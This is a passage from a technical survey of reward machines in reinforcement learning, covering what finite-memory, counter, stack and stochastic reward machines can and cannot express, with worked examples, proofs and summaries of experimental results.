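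Now suppose both conditions hold. Then each value has its own automaton, and we can run all the automata in parallel. Their joint state is a list of one state from each, and there are finitely many such lists. After any non-empty string, exactly one automaton accepts, because the string is assigned exactly one value. A reward machine can therefore use the lists as its states and, at each step, output the value whose automaton has just accepted.

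Toro Icarte and colleagues state a version of this result in which each symbol is a transition (s, a, s′). That version also covers general reward machines, which assign a Markov reward function to each machine state, because such a function takes finitely many values in a finite environment.

The same reasoning gives the smallest number of states a machine needs. Two histories can share a state exactly when every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. In the corridor, n and n o can share a state because Bob has no coffee after either. The histories n and c cannot, because visiting the office earns 0 after n and 1 after c. The smallest machine has one state for each group of histories that can share a state, and if there are infinitely many groups, no finite machine produces the reward.

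### From a formula to a machine

A designer may prefer to write a sentence about the task instead of a table of states. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes reward machines as a common format into which a program can translate many specification languages. The designer writes pairs (r : φ) of a number r and a formula φ. After every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far.

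One of these languages is linear temporal logic over finite runs, or LTLf. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. Camacho and colleagues use it to state the office task of delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, with a reward of 1:

always (not decoration), and eventually (coffee and eventually office), and always (if coffee, then from then on: office if and only if this is the last step)

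The translation has two stages. The first turns the formula into an automaton that accepts the histories for which the formula is true. This automaton has four states and is shown here for steps with at most one event.

| State | Coffee | Office | Decoration | No event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no coffee yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ | q₀ |
| q₁: has coffee | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| q₂: has just delivered (accepting) | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |
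| q₃: the formula can no longer become true | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

Every arrow out of q₂ leads to q₃ because another step means that Bob's arrival at the office was not the last step, which violates the final clause. The second stage puts a reward of 1 on the arrow into q₂ and 0 on every other arrow. No reward follows after reaching q₂ or q₃, so we can merge them into a terminal state. The result is the coffee machine from the previous section, with the extra arrows for decorations.

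Without the final clause, the formula stays true after the delivery, so Alice gives Bob a reward of 1 at every later step until he breaks something. In the corridor, a delivery at time 2 would be worth 8.1 instead of 0.81.

When Alice writes several formulas, the reward machine runs all their automata side by side, as in the proof above. If the automata have m₁, m₂, …, mₙ states, the machine has at most m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ states. Three automata with four states each could need a machine with 64 states.

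A single formula can require far more states, because the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Suppose Bob walks past signs that each show a code of n binary digits, and Alice wants him to stop at a sign whose code he has already seen. A formula can compare two codes digit by digit, so its length grows only as about n². But the automaton has to remember which of the 2ⁿ codes have appeared. With three digits there are 8 codes and 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. With five digits there are 32 codes and more than four billion sets. Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation programs still work well in practice, and many formulas a designer would write resemble the coffee example more than this one.

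The choice of language also affects what Alice can express. LTLf cannot express that Bob has collected an even number of parcels, although a two-state machine can track whether the number is even. Regular expressions can describe every regular language, and so can linear dynamic logic, a more expressive relative of LTLf.

### As many deliveries as parcels

Bob collects parcels at a depot until there are none left, and the number varies from day to day. He then goes to a customer's door, performs the action "deliver" some number of times, and presses a button marked "done". Alice wants to give him a reward of 1 at the end if the number of deliveries equals the number of parcels he collected, and 0 otherwise. The environment's states record where Bob is and whether the depot is empty, but not how many parcels he collected.

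Suppose a reward machine with m states could do this. Bob could have collected 0, 1, 2, …, or m parcels, which gives m + 1 histories. That is more than the number of states, so two of these histories, with i and j parcels (i < j), leave the machine in the same state. Let Bob make i deliveries and press "done" after each of the two. From the shared state the machine goes through the same steps both times, so it makes the same payment at the end. But Alice wanted to pay 1 if Bob had collected i parcels and 0 if he had collected j, so no reward machine can do this, however many states it has.

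After collecting either i or j parcels, Bob is at the same empty depot with the machine in the same state, so he is in the same product state and the same continuations are optimal. If i deliveries are optimal after he has collected i parcels, they are also optimal after he has collected j. Therefore, whatever payments Alice chooses, no finite reward machine can make the right number of deliveries optimal, and every wrong number worse, for every possible number of parcels.

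Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example of an inexpressible reward, one that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. Such a reward is inexpressible only if the count has no limit. A machine with four states can reward Bob on his third visit and never again, so *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) goes too far when it says that reward machines cannot solve any problem that involves counting visits.

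### What a bound buys

If the depot never holds more than M parcels, a finite machine is enough. It needs one state for each number of parcels still to deliver, from 0 to M, and one for having delivered too many. That makes M + 2 states besides the terminal one. No smaller machine would work, because any two of these situations require different rewards after some continuation. The machine needs 5 states for a depot with up to 3 parcels and 1,002 for one with up to 1,000.

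Limiting the length of a run is even more powerful, because there are then finitely many possible histories and a machine with one state for each can produce any reward. That machine may need an absurd number of states, since four symbols make about a trillion strings of length 20. Discounting has a similar effect on runs of unlimited length. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, a machine that gives the correct rewards for the first 100 steps and zero afterwards changes every policy's value by less than 0.0003.

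For a robot whose battery eventually runs out, the difference between regular and non-regular tasks is therefore largely a matter of how big the machine must be. The impossibility proof shows that no single finite machine works for every number of parcels, but the designer only needs one that works for the largest realistic number. The designer has to work out how many states that machine needs and whether Bob can still learn with that many.

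### Adding counters

Bester and colleagues add counters to the machine. Their counting reward automaton has finitely many states and a fixed number of counters, each holding a whole number that is zero or more. Each arrow can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract 1 from it, and the choice of arrow can depend on whether a counter is zero.

One counter and one working state are enough for the parcel task. Collecting a parcel adds 1 to the counter. Delivering one subtracts 1, or fails the task if the counter is already zero. Pressing "done" gives a reward of 1 if the counter is zero. With two counters, the automaton can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of an unrestricted computer, if it can take extra internal steps between events.

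Bester and colleagues compared machine sizes on an office task in which the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. Their automaton has two counters and three non-terminal states (collecting, making coffee and delivering), however much mail there is. The equivalent reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values. The researchers had to write a program to generate it, and they point out that such a machine is hard to check for mistakes.

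Counters shorten Alice's description of the task, but they do not reduce the memory Bob uses. His product state includes the counter values, so a table of action values has about as many entries as it would with the larger reward machine. With three stages and two counters that each run from 0 to 10, there can be 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 combinations for each position in the office.

In another experiment, the agent had to visit the letter A N times, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times. Over 40 trials, it learned in fewer steps with a counting automaton than with reward machines. However, the comparison used a separate reward machine for each N, and the agent had to learn a new policy for each one. A single larger machine could have covered all the values tested, so part of the advantage comes from the choice to use separate machines.

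### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead. A stack is a pile of symbols. The machine can add symbols to the pile, but it can see and remove only the top one. These machines can reward behaviour that belongs to a deterministic context-free language, a class that includes the language of correctly nested brackets. They are more expressive than automata with one counter and less expressive than automata with two.

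In the main example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then return to the entrance by retracing its path exactly. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, it removes the top move and checks that the agent makes the opposite one. A single counter could store the length of the path but not its turns.

If Bob's policy can depend on the whole stack, a table of it needs an entry for every possible stack in every position. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks. But to retrace his steps, Bob needs to know only his latest unreversed move, which is on top of the stack. A policy that sees only the top symbol has at most five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Bob can behave well with this policy even though the reward still depends on his whole path.

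Varricchione and colleagues tested this in mazes of three sizes with four agents, all of which used versions of Q-learning. Two agents had a pushdown reward machine and two had a counting automaton. One of the counting agents also learned from what would have happened with other counter values.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees the top symbol | learned | learned | learned |
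| Stack, sees all symbols | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, with hypothetical updates | failed | failed | failed |

The counting automaton had to encode the path as one large number in base 4. Since each arrow can only add a fixed amount, the number of internal operations grew exponentially with the length of the path. Episodes also had a real-time limit, which probably ended many of them early. The table therefore reflects the time needed to run the automaton as well as the difficulty of learning from it.

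On a version of the letter task where the agent had to visit C as often as it had visited A, counters did much better. The agent with hypothetical updates and the one that saw the top of the stack both learned the task. The other two improved only near the end of training. The researchers left out the counting agents in mazes with several treasures. The agent that saw the top of the stack learned both the 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes, and the one that saw the full stack learned neither.

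These results are due more to the small policy than to the expressive power of the stack. Both stack agents had the same reward machine, yet one failed where the other succeeded. Every episode also had a maximum length, so an ordinary reward machine could have expressed each task, though the experiments did not include one. It would have needed very many states in the larger mazes, but Bob could in principle have acted on a short summary of the machine's state, too.

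Some tasks require the agent to see the whole stack. In another test, the stack held between one and five paint stains, and the agent had to ask for the right amount of soap. Each request for i units carried a penalty of i/(i + 1), so five requests for one unit gave a total penalty of 2.5, while a single request for five gave 0.83. The agent needed to see how many stains there were to choose the best request, and only the agent that could see all five symbols performed optimally.

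Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when the top k symbols of the stack are enough. The test passes if situations that differ only below those symbols all have the same value and the same optimal actions. Requiring equal values is stricter than necessary. In the maze, a longer way back lowers the value of a situation without changing the best next move, so the test can fail even though the top symbol is enough.

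Another experiment compared the pushdown machine with neural networks in a world of moving balls. The agent first had to touch eight numbered balls, which put "odd" or "even" on the stack, and then work through the stack by touching one of two other balls. An agent with the machine was given what it needed to remember, and it learned the task on both a smaller and a larger map. A recurrent network had to discover what to remember. It improved on the smaller map but remained unreliable, and it made no progress on the larger one.

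A final experiment trained agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. Agents that split the task into separately learned sub-tasks eventually completed all eight consistently, while agents using plain Q-learning improved but did not reach that level.

### Storing values from events

Machines with counters or stacks still read symbols from a fixed list. If a display at the depot shows the number of parcels, Alice needs a separate event for each number it might show. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) avoid this in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* by using a language designed to check whether running software behaves correctly. A specification in this language can store a value from an event in a variable and use it later.

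The specification changes after each event to describe what remains to be done. If it starts as "read a number n, then deliver n times" and the display shows 7, it becomes "deliver 7 times", then "deliver 6 times" after one delivery. The remaining specification serves as the machine's state. Because there can be infinitely many remaining specifications, these reward machines may have infinitely many states, in which case the usual guarantees for tabular learning no longer apply.

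Donnelly and colleagues tested their machines on a letter task in which A shows a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent must then visit B, C and finally D, N times. They compared their method with counting automata, running each method 20 times for each N. For N up to 3, their method learned faster than a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning, but slower than one with hypothetical updates. For N above 3, only their method learned the task.

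The counting automaton was bound to fail above 3 because the researchers had given it events only for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a limit they acknowledge was arbitrary. A designer could extend the list to 10, so the experiment shows that variables are convenient but provides little evidence about which tasks counters can express.

A second experiment fixed N at 1 and compared agents that could see the remaining specification with one that could not. Within 1,000 episodes, the agents that saw it learned to succeed every time, with or without extra rewards for progress. The other agent never learned the task reliably, because moving to C sometimes led to success and sometimes to failure for reasons it could not observe.

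Donnelly and colleagues also compare how the size of a specification grows. In their example, the agent visits A some number of times, then B, and must finish at C if it visited A fewer than M times, or at D otherwise. An ordinary reward machine needs about M states for this, while a specification in their language only has to compare the stored number with M.

One counter is enough for a counting automaton, although they argue that these automata also need about M states or counters because the only test available is whether a counter is zero. With M = 5, the first visit to A can add 4 to the counter, and each later visit can subtract 1 until it reaches zero. At B, the counter is above zero exactly if there were fewer than five visits. For another threshold, Alice only changes the amount added on the first visit.

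Donnelly and colleagues show that the monitoring language can express every regular language and some non-regular ones, but its full expressive power is still unknown. They leave open exactly how it compares with counting automata.

### Noisy rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, each transition of the machine has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Its example is a miner who must fetch equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market where prices vary. The same sequence of events might earn a reward of 0.95 on one day and 1 on another.

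The machine still has finitely many states, so it can't distinguish more histories than an ordinary one. It also expresses no additional tasks through expected return, because replacing every distribution with its mean doesn't change any policy's value. The paper uses the related result that two machines with the same mean outputs have the same optimal policy.

The distributions matter when Bob has to work out the machine from experience. Existing methods look for a machine that reproduces every observed reward exactly. No machine can do this if identical event sequences earn different rewards. If the sequences differ slightly, the machine grows as it fits the noise. The new algorithm accepts any machine whose mean rewards lie within a known distance of the observed rewards. It also assumes that the noise does not hide the difference between two outputs with different means.

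Across ten runs of the mining task, this algorithm reached the optimal policy sooner than a method that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. A standard method for learning reward machines ran out of time as its machines kept growing. In a farming task where the same run rarely occurred twice, the averaging method stalled because it needed repetitions, while the new algorithm still found the optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

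*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) also allows the machine's next state to be random, so an event might move the task forward only some of the time.

### Events without a name

These results concern strings of events, and the labelling function determines what those strings contain. If two histories produce the same string, a machine with fixed numerical outputs must give them the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* points out that without a suitable event, such a machine cannot even reward Bob for reaching a particular cell, even though that reward is Markov.

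A general reward machine partly avoids this problem, because its reward functions take the transition itself as input. If no event marks the lab, the machine can still reward Bob each time he enters. However, it cannot reward only the first entry, because its state changes only in response to defined events and so cannot record that he has already been there.

Better events can also make a task easier. If the environment includes a sensor on Bob's cart, and the labelling function reports whether the cart is empty, Alice no longer needs to count parcels. She can pay Bob if the cart is empty when he presses "done" and he never made a delivery with an empty cart. A machine with two ordinary states can check this for any number of parcels. The count is now stored in the environment, whose states must record the contents of the cart.

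*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. One safe choice is to make every transition its own event, but the machine then needs rules for every transition and works only in that environment.

Symbolic reward machines replace event names with conditions on the state, such as "x is between 3 and 5". This removes the separate labelling function and works with continuous coordinates. Alice still has to write the conditions or let an algorithm learn them. No condition on the coordinates can detect anything the coordinates leave out. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) considers the harder problem where both the machine and the labelling function are unknown.

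Real detectors also make mistakes, and a single mistake can leave a reward machine in the wrong state. Suppose a camera wrongly reports coffee in 1% of steps. Over 50 steps without any coffee, there is a 39% chance of at least one false report, which would move the reward machine to the state for having coffee and keep it there. Bob would then go straight to the office without any coffee.

Parac and colleagues handle this by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of a single definite state. Their method also learns the machine from unreliable event reports, giving more weight to runs in which the detectors were fairly certain. In tests with several levels of noise, it performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than a recurrent network. Someone still had to choose the events and supply a detector for each one.

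## Objectives that finite memory does not rescue

Counters and stacks help when a task needs more memory than a finite machine has. Other tasks can't be expressed no matter how much of the past Alice's reward depends on. We can find these tasks by revisiting the earlier failures, this time giving Alice a reward machine and a discount factor below 1.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they either proved that the first formalism can produce all of the second's policy orderings in every environment, or found an environment where it cannot.

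Reward machines rank near the bottom in expressiveness. They are above Markov rewards, because a one-state machine is a Markov reward and a larger one can express the XOR ranking. They are below functions that assign a number to each complete trajectory and score a policy by the expected number. A direct ranking of all policies is at the top because it can express any objective, but it gives Bob no signal to learn from. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

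Five of the more practical formalisms can't be ordered by expressiveness, because for any two of them, each can express a ranking that the other cannot.

| Formalism | Score of a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of the machine's rewards | "Never leave" first, all policies that eventually leave tied below it |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run satisfies a formula | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in an environment without chance |
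| Limit-average reward | Long-run average of a Markov reward per step | One route above another when both end in the same loop |
| Regularised objective | Expected return with a bonus or penalty that depends on the action probabilities | The XOR ranking |
| Nonlinear function of expected return | f(J) for one Markov reward and any function f | Policies ranked by how soon they have used all three actions |

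Temporal logic fails in its row because a deterministic policy then produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, which gives only two levels. The limit average fails because it depends only on the final loop. A Markov reward can express both rankings, and so can the other three formalisms, which all include Markov rewards as a special case.

A regularised objective fails on XOR for the same reason a Markov reward does. The penalty depends on the action probabilities in the current state, so for a deterministic policy it only adds a fixed amount to each choice. The values of the two acceptable policies still add up to the same total as the values of the two rejected ones.

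The last row uses an environment with one state and three actions. A reward machine gives a single reward of 1, when Bob has used all three actions. Suppose a Markov reward is highest for a, lowest for c and in between for b. Then always choosing b has the same expected return as some mixture of all three actions. Any function of the expected return gives these two policies the same value, but only the mixture ever receives the machine's reward. If two actions have equal Markov rewards, a similar tie occurs between a policy that uses two actions and one that uses all three.

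### What the restriction to stationary policies hides

Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, including ones that randomise, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce such policies. Their impossibility results still hold when history-dependent policies are included, since a formalism that can't rank the stationary policies correctly can't correctly rank a larger set that contains them. Their positive results don't always extend to the larger set.

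For stationary policies, a ranking of occupancy measures can reproduce any ranking by a reward machine. This fails when policies can depend on the past. Suppose there is one state, two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. An agent can toss a fair coin once and repeat the chosen action forever, or toss the coin again at every step. Both policies have an expected discounted count of 5 for each action, so their occupancy measures are equal and any ranking of occupancy measures must tie them. But a reward machine that gives 1 whenever the agent switches actions ranks the second policy higher, because its expected discounted return is 4.5 and the first policy's is 0.

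The comparison also leaves out much of what makes reward machines useful, because it ranks only stationary policies on the cells. In the coffee corridor, the best of these is worth 0.57, while a policy that also uses the machine state is worth 0.81.

Testing whether a function of complete trajectories can express a task helps diagnose why a Markov reward cannot. If no such function can, more memory will not help. If one can but no discounted reward can, even with the full history, discounting is the obstacle. If a discounted reward on the full history can express the task, the remaining problem is how much memory it needs.

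### Tasks that depend on an infinite run

Suppose Bob must visit room A infinitely often, and he can always walk to A or stay away from it. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 100 steps add less than 0.0003 to his return, but those first 100 steps don't affect whether he visits A infinitely often.

No discounted reward of this kind can give every good run a higher return than every bad one. Suppose one did, and take any good run g and any bad run b. If Bob copies b for 100 steps and then keeps returning to A, the new run is good, but its return is within 0.0003 of b's. If he copies g for 100 steps and then stays away from A, the new run is bad, but its return is within 0.0003 of g's. The new good run must have a higher return than the new bad one, so b's return can be at most 0.0006 below g's. Copying for longer shrinks this margin towards zero, so b's return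 must be at least as high as g's, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument works for any amount of memory. It also shows that the value of a policy under a reward machine changes continuously with the policy, because a tiny change in the action probabilities barely alters what happens in the early steps, and the later steps add little to the value.

Subramani and colleagues use a continuity argument for the "never leave" ranking. Suppose Bob is in a room and leaves it for good with probability α at each step. If α is above 0, he is certain to leave eventually, so a formula for "never leave" gives every such policy a score of 0 and gives the policy with α = 0 a score of 1. If Alice instead gives him a reward of 1 for each step he stays, with γ = 0.9, his expected return changes continuously with α, including at α = 0.

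| α | Probability of never leaving | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.08 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a reward machine tied all the policies with α above 0, continuity would force α = 0 to tie with them as well.

The discounted ranking is more sensible for many purposes. With α = 0.001, Bob stays for about 1,000 steps on average, and Alice would rarely want to treat that the same as leaving at once. The failure matters when she cares only about what eventually happens, or when a very long run makes a small risk per step unacceptable.

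### Reaching a goal with the highest probability

Discounting can also make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose Bob can take a quick route, which reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves him stuck. He can instead go to a waiting room where the door to the goal opens with a fixed probability at each step, so he is certain to get through eventually. Alice gives him a reward of 1 when he reaches the goal.

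| Discount factor | Chance the door opens | Value of quick route | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

A higher discount factor corrects the first case, but the error returns if the door is slower. If Alice knows the probabilities, she can choose a discount factor close enough to 1, but otherwise she cannot tell how close is enough.

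Alur and colleagues prove that, in their example, every choice of reward machine and discount factor makes a wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities. They start with a door that never opens and a quick route that always works. Any suitable reward must then give the quick route a higher return, by some margin. They next suppose that the door can open, but so rarely that Bob almost always spends the early steps, which discounting weights most heavily, in the waiting room. The quick route can now fail, but so rarely that it keeps most of its margin. It therefore still has the higher return, although only waiting is certain to succeed.

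The proof doesn't use the machine's finite memory, so it also covers rewards that depend on the complete history, but it assumes that rewards are bounded. If Alice could give a reward of γ⁻ᵗ for an arrival at time t, this would exactly cancel the discount, and the expected return would be the probability of success. With γ = 0.9, she would have to give about 37,600 at time 100, and the reward would grow without limit as t increased. No finite machine can do this, because it has only finitely many reward values.

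### Averaging instead of discounting

Under a limit-average objective, Bob's score is his average reward per step over an endless run. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 at each step until Bob reaches the goal and 1 at each step afterwards. The quick route has an expected average of 0.9 and the waiting room has 1, however rarely the door opens. For a safety task, the machine gives 1 at each step until the first violation and 0 from then on. In both cases, the expected average equals the probability of success.

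Visiting A infinitely often is a harder objective to express. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 on each visit and on each of the nine steps after it. One route takes Bob to A at every step with probability 0.99 and otherwise traps him elsewhere, so its expected average reward is 0.99. Another is certain to bring him back every 1,000 steps, for an average reward of 0.01. Alice prefers the second route because it guarantees that Bob keeps returning, but the first is optimal under this machine. A machine with more states could keep rewarding Bob for longer after each visit, but the same problem would arise if the visits were further apart. If it rewarded him forever after one visit, he would have no reason to return.

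Alur and colleagues prove that every machine that reads only event names has this problem in at least one environment. They leave open whether a machine designed for a known list of states and actions could succeed when the transition probabilities are unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can for all ω-regular tasks, the counterpart of regular languages for infinite runs. These include every task that linear temporal logic can express. Finite automata can recognise all ω-regular tasks using a condition on which states occur infinitely often.

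The paper also shows that averaging rewards is not enough on its own. A car can stay on the road or drive to a petrol station and back, and it must visit the station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car on the road forever, so its average reward is the reward for staying on the road. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so no Markov reward can make only the right behaviour optimal, even if all the probabilities are known. A reward machine with three states can. It tracks whether the car has made zero, one, or more than one visit, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

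The general construction pairs each environment state with a state of an automaton for the task. It then looks for regions of these pairs where Bob can stay forever and still get from any pair to any other. A successful run almost surely settles in a region that contains what the task requires. But if every step in such a region earned a reward of 1, Bob could stay in one corner and never go to A. So the construction chooses one action for each pair so that following these actions keeps taking Bob through the whole of a suitable region. Only runs that eventually always follow these actions have an average reward of 1.

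This solves the problem of rare visits. A 1,000-step circuit through A earns reward at every step, not just near A. The machine can track progress along the circuit because it reads states and actions, whereas 999 of the 1,000 steps look identical from event names alone. This simpler version requires Alice to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The paper's full construction requires neither.

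The translation preserves optimal policies but not the full ranking of policies. It also gives Bob no reason to start the circuit early, because his average reward is still 1 if he first spends a million steps elsewhere.

### Learning without a deadline

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also proves that Bob can learn optimal policies for these tasks in the limit, by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. However, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps fixed in advance from the size of the problem and the required accuracy, as Alur and colleagues prove for safety and reachability. In the waiting room, for example, a door that has stayed shut for a million steps may never open, or it may open once in ten million steps. Waiting succeeds with probability 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but Bob can't yet tell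 which case he is in.

Many learning algorithms also rely on resets, which return Bob to the starting state after each attempt. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for some tasks. Average-reward algorithms typically assume that Bob can reach every state from every other. Adding a machine can make this assumption false even if it is true of the environment. In the petrol-station machine, for instance, the count can never go back to zero, so one extra visit ruins the rest of Bob's only run.

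Kazemi and colleagues therefore consider tasks that no finite beginning can spoil, such as visiting A infinitely often. For these tasks, they build machines that keep all the product states connected. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including where earlier methods failed.

Alice can turn any other satisfiable task into one of this kind by requiring only that it hold from some point onwards, but this may weaken the task a lot. For example, "never break a decoration" becomes "break only finitely many decorations", which allows Bob to break a thousand before he learns to avoid them.

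### An infinite task with rewards on top

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A dangling wire blocks the direct path between rooms A and B. The robot can try to repair the wire, with a one in five chance of being disabled, or it can go from A to B through the other two rooms and then retrace its steps.

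Suppose each walk between neighbouring rooms takes one step, the repair takes no time, and every complete round earns a reward of 1. A round takes four steps after a successful repair and six by the safe route. With γ = 0.9, the risky policy is worth 1.70 and the safe one 1.26. The risky policy also has the higher average reward, at 0.8/4 = 0.2 per step compared with 1/6 ≈ 0.17. Rewarding each round lets faster rounds make up for a lower chance of survival, whatever the discount factor.

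The translation to average rewards would instead give a reward of 1 for each step of a lasting patrol, so the safe policy would score 1 and the risky one 0.8. But the score wouldn't depend on how fast the robot completes its rounds. Hahn and colleagues account for both safety and speed by marking some of the machine's states or transitions as accepting. The robot first maximises the probability of reaching these infinitely often, and uses the discounted reward only to break ties. In their test, Q-learning found the safe patrol.

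An infinite task combined with a discounted reward may have no optimal policy. Suppose Bob must visit A infinitely often, and each visit carries a penalty of 1. If he delays all his visits by ten steps, he still completes the task, but with γ = 0.9 his total discounted penalty falls to 35% of what it was. He can always improve his policy by waiting longer, but if he waits forever, he fails the task. The grid-world laboratory in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem with penalties for decontamination. The designer prevents it by also rewarding the robot for visiting the laboratories, so that postponing visits loses more in rewards than it avoids in penalties.

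### Scores that are not averages over runs

In the max-min example, Bob chooses once between action a, with rewards (1, 0), and action b, with rewards (0, 1). Alice wants him to maximize the lower of his two expected values, so the best policy is to choose by a fair coin toss.

However many states a reward machine has, there are still only two possible runs here, and the value of the coin toss is the average of their returns. Memory can change the return of each run, but a policy's value is still an average of those returns, so the machine fails for the same reason as a Markov reward.

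Memory does help if Alice cares about the lower total within each run. Suppose Bob chooses twice, without discounting. The lower total is 1 if he takes a once and b once, and 0 if he repeats an action. A reward machine can express this exactly by recording the first action and giving a reward of 1 if the second is different. Whether memory helps here depends on whether Alice takes the minimum before or after averaging over runs.

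Subramani and colleagues give two more examples of objectives that no function of complete trajectories can express. In one, Alice wants a particular outcome to have a probability of at least ½ and does not care how far above ½ it goes. A guaranteed outcome must then tie with a coin toss, and both must be better than no chance at all. This is impossible because the coin toss's expected value is the average of the other two values, and it can equal the higher one only if both are the same.

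The other example is a penalty for randomness, under which "always a" and "always b" tie and every mixture is worse. A run shows which action Bob took but not how likely he was to take it. Under any reward that depends only on the run, the mixtures must tie with the two pure policies. A regularised objective can express this ranking because its penalty depends on the action probabilities.

If the environment first shows Bob the result of a fair coin toss, Alice can reward him for taking a on heads and b on tails. This makes a policy with the right overall mixture of actions optimal without a reward machine. But she must already know that the right probability is ½, and the reward still doesn't reproduce the max-min ranking of the other policies.

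A more general remedy is to score policies with a function of several expected returns. Subramani and colleagues give each transition its own reward function, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for the rest, so the list of expected returns is the occupancy measure. A function of this list can express max-min, thresholds and, for stationary policies, everything a reward machine can. However, an environment with ten states and four actions would need 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 reward functions, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that such general objectives are intractable to optimise. Adjusting the weights on a few objectives during training is the more practical version of this idea.

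This remedy fails for some strict priorities, because no real-valued score can express them. Suppose Bob takes a good first action with probability x and a good second action with probability y. Alice compares policies by x, and uses y only to break ties. For each x, the scores from y = 0 to y = 1 would have to span a range that doesn't overlap with the range for any other x. Each range would contain at least one fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of x between 0 and 1, so no such score exists. Alice has to keep the two objectives in an ordered list, as earlier algorithms for strict priorities do.

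### Risk

Memory can help when the objective is a cautious utility of the return, because that objective is an average over runs. In the earlier example, Bob arrives with either 0 or 20 and chooses between a safe 5 and an even gamble on 11 or 0. His utility is the square root of his final total. No Markov reward could make him take the safe 5 when he arrives with 0 and gamble when he arrives with 20.

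A reward machine can store what he has collected and pay the increase in utility at each step.

| Already collected | Expected payment for safe option | Expected payment for gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½√11 = 1.66 |
| 20 | √25 − √20 = 0.528 | ½(√31 − √20) = 0.548 |

Bob now makes the right choice in both cases. The machine's rewards over a run add up to the utility of the final total minus that of the starting total, so the machine also ranks all other policies correctly. With discounting, it stores the discounted total and divides its reward at time t by γᵗ. If the number of steps is fixed, there are finitely many totals and rewards, so a finite machine is exact.

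If runs can be any length, the number of possible totals can grow without bound. Two different totals reached at the same time step can share a machine state only if later rewards would add the same utility to both. Under a strictly concave utility, the same rewards add less to a larger total, so the two totals need separate states. A finite machine can still approximate the objective. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the utility function has a slope of at most 1. A machine that ignores everything after 100 steps and rounds the running total to the nearest 0.0001 at each step gives any policy's value with an error of less than 0.006, but it may need about 10 million states. It could also misrank two policies whose values are very close.

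Subramani and colleagues prove that an unrestricted utility function of the return can express any function of complete trajectories. Suppose an environment has nine transitions, each with a different reward from 0 to 8, and γ is 0.1. The digits of the return then record the whole run, so a utility function can assign any score to it. Subramani and colleagues point out that computers store numbers with limited precision. A standard floating-point number has about 16 decimal digits, which would be enough for only about 16 steps.

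### Variance

Variance is another measure of risk, but no fixed function of a single return has the variance as its expected value. The variance is the expected square of the return minus the square of the expected return, and the second term depends on the whole distribution over runs.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, Bob first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Alice scores him by the mean of his total reward minus 4 times the variance of that total. Bowling and colleagues remark that augmenting the state is enough to handle this case. If the state records the first reward, Bob has four deterministic policies.

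| Policy | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Always take 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Repeat the first reward | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |

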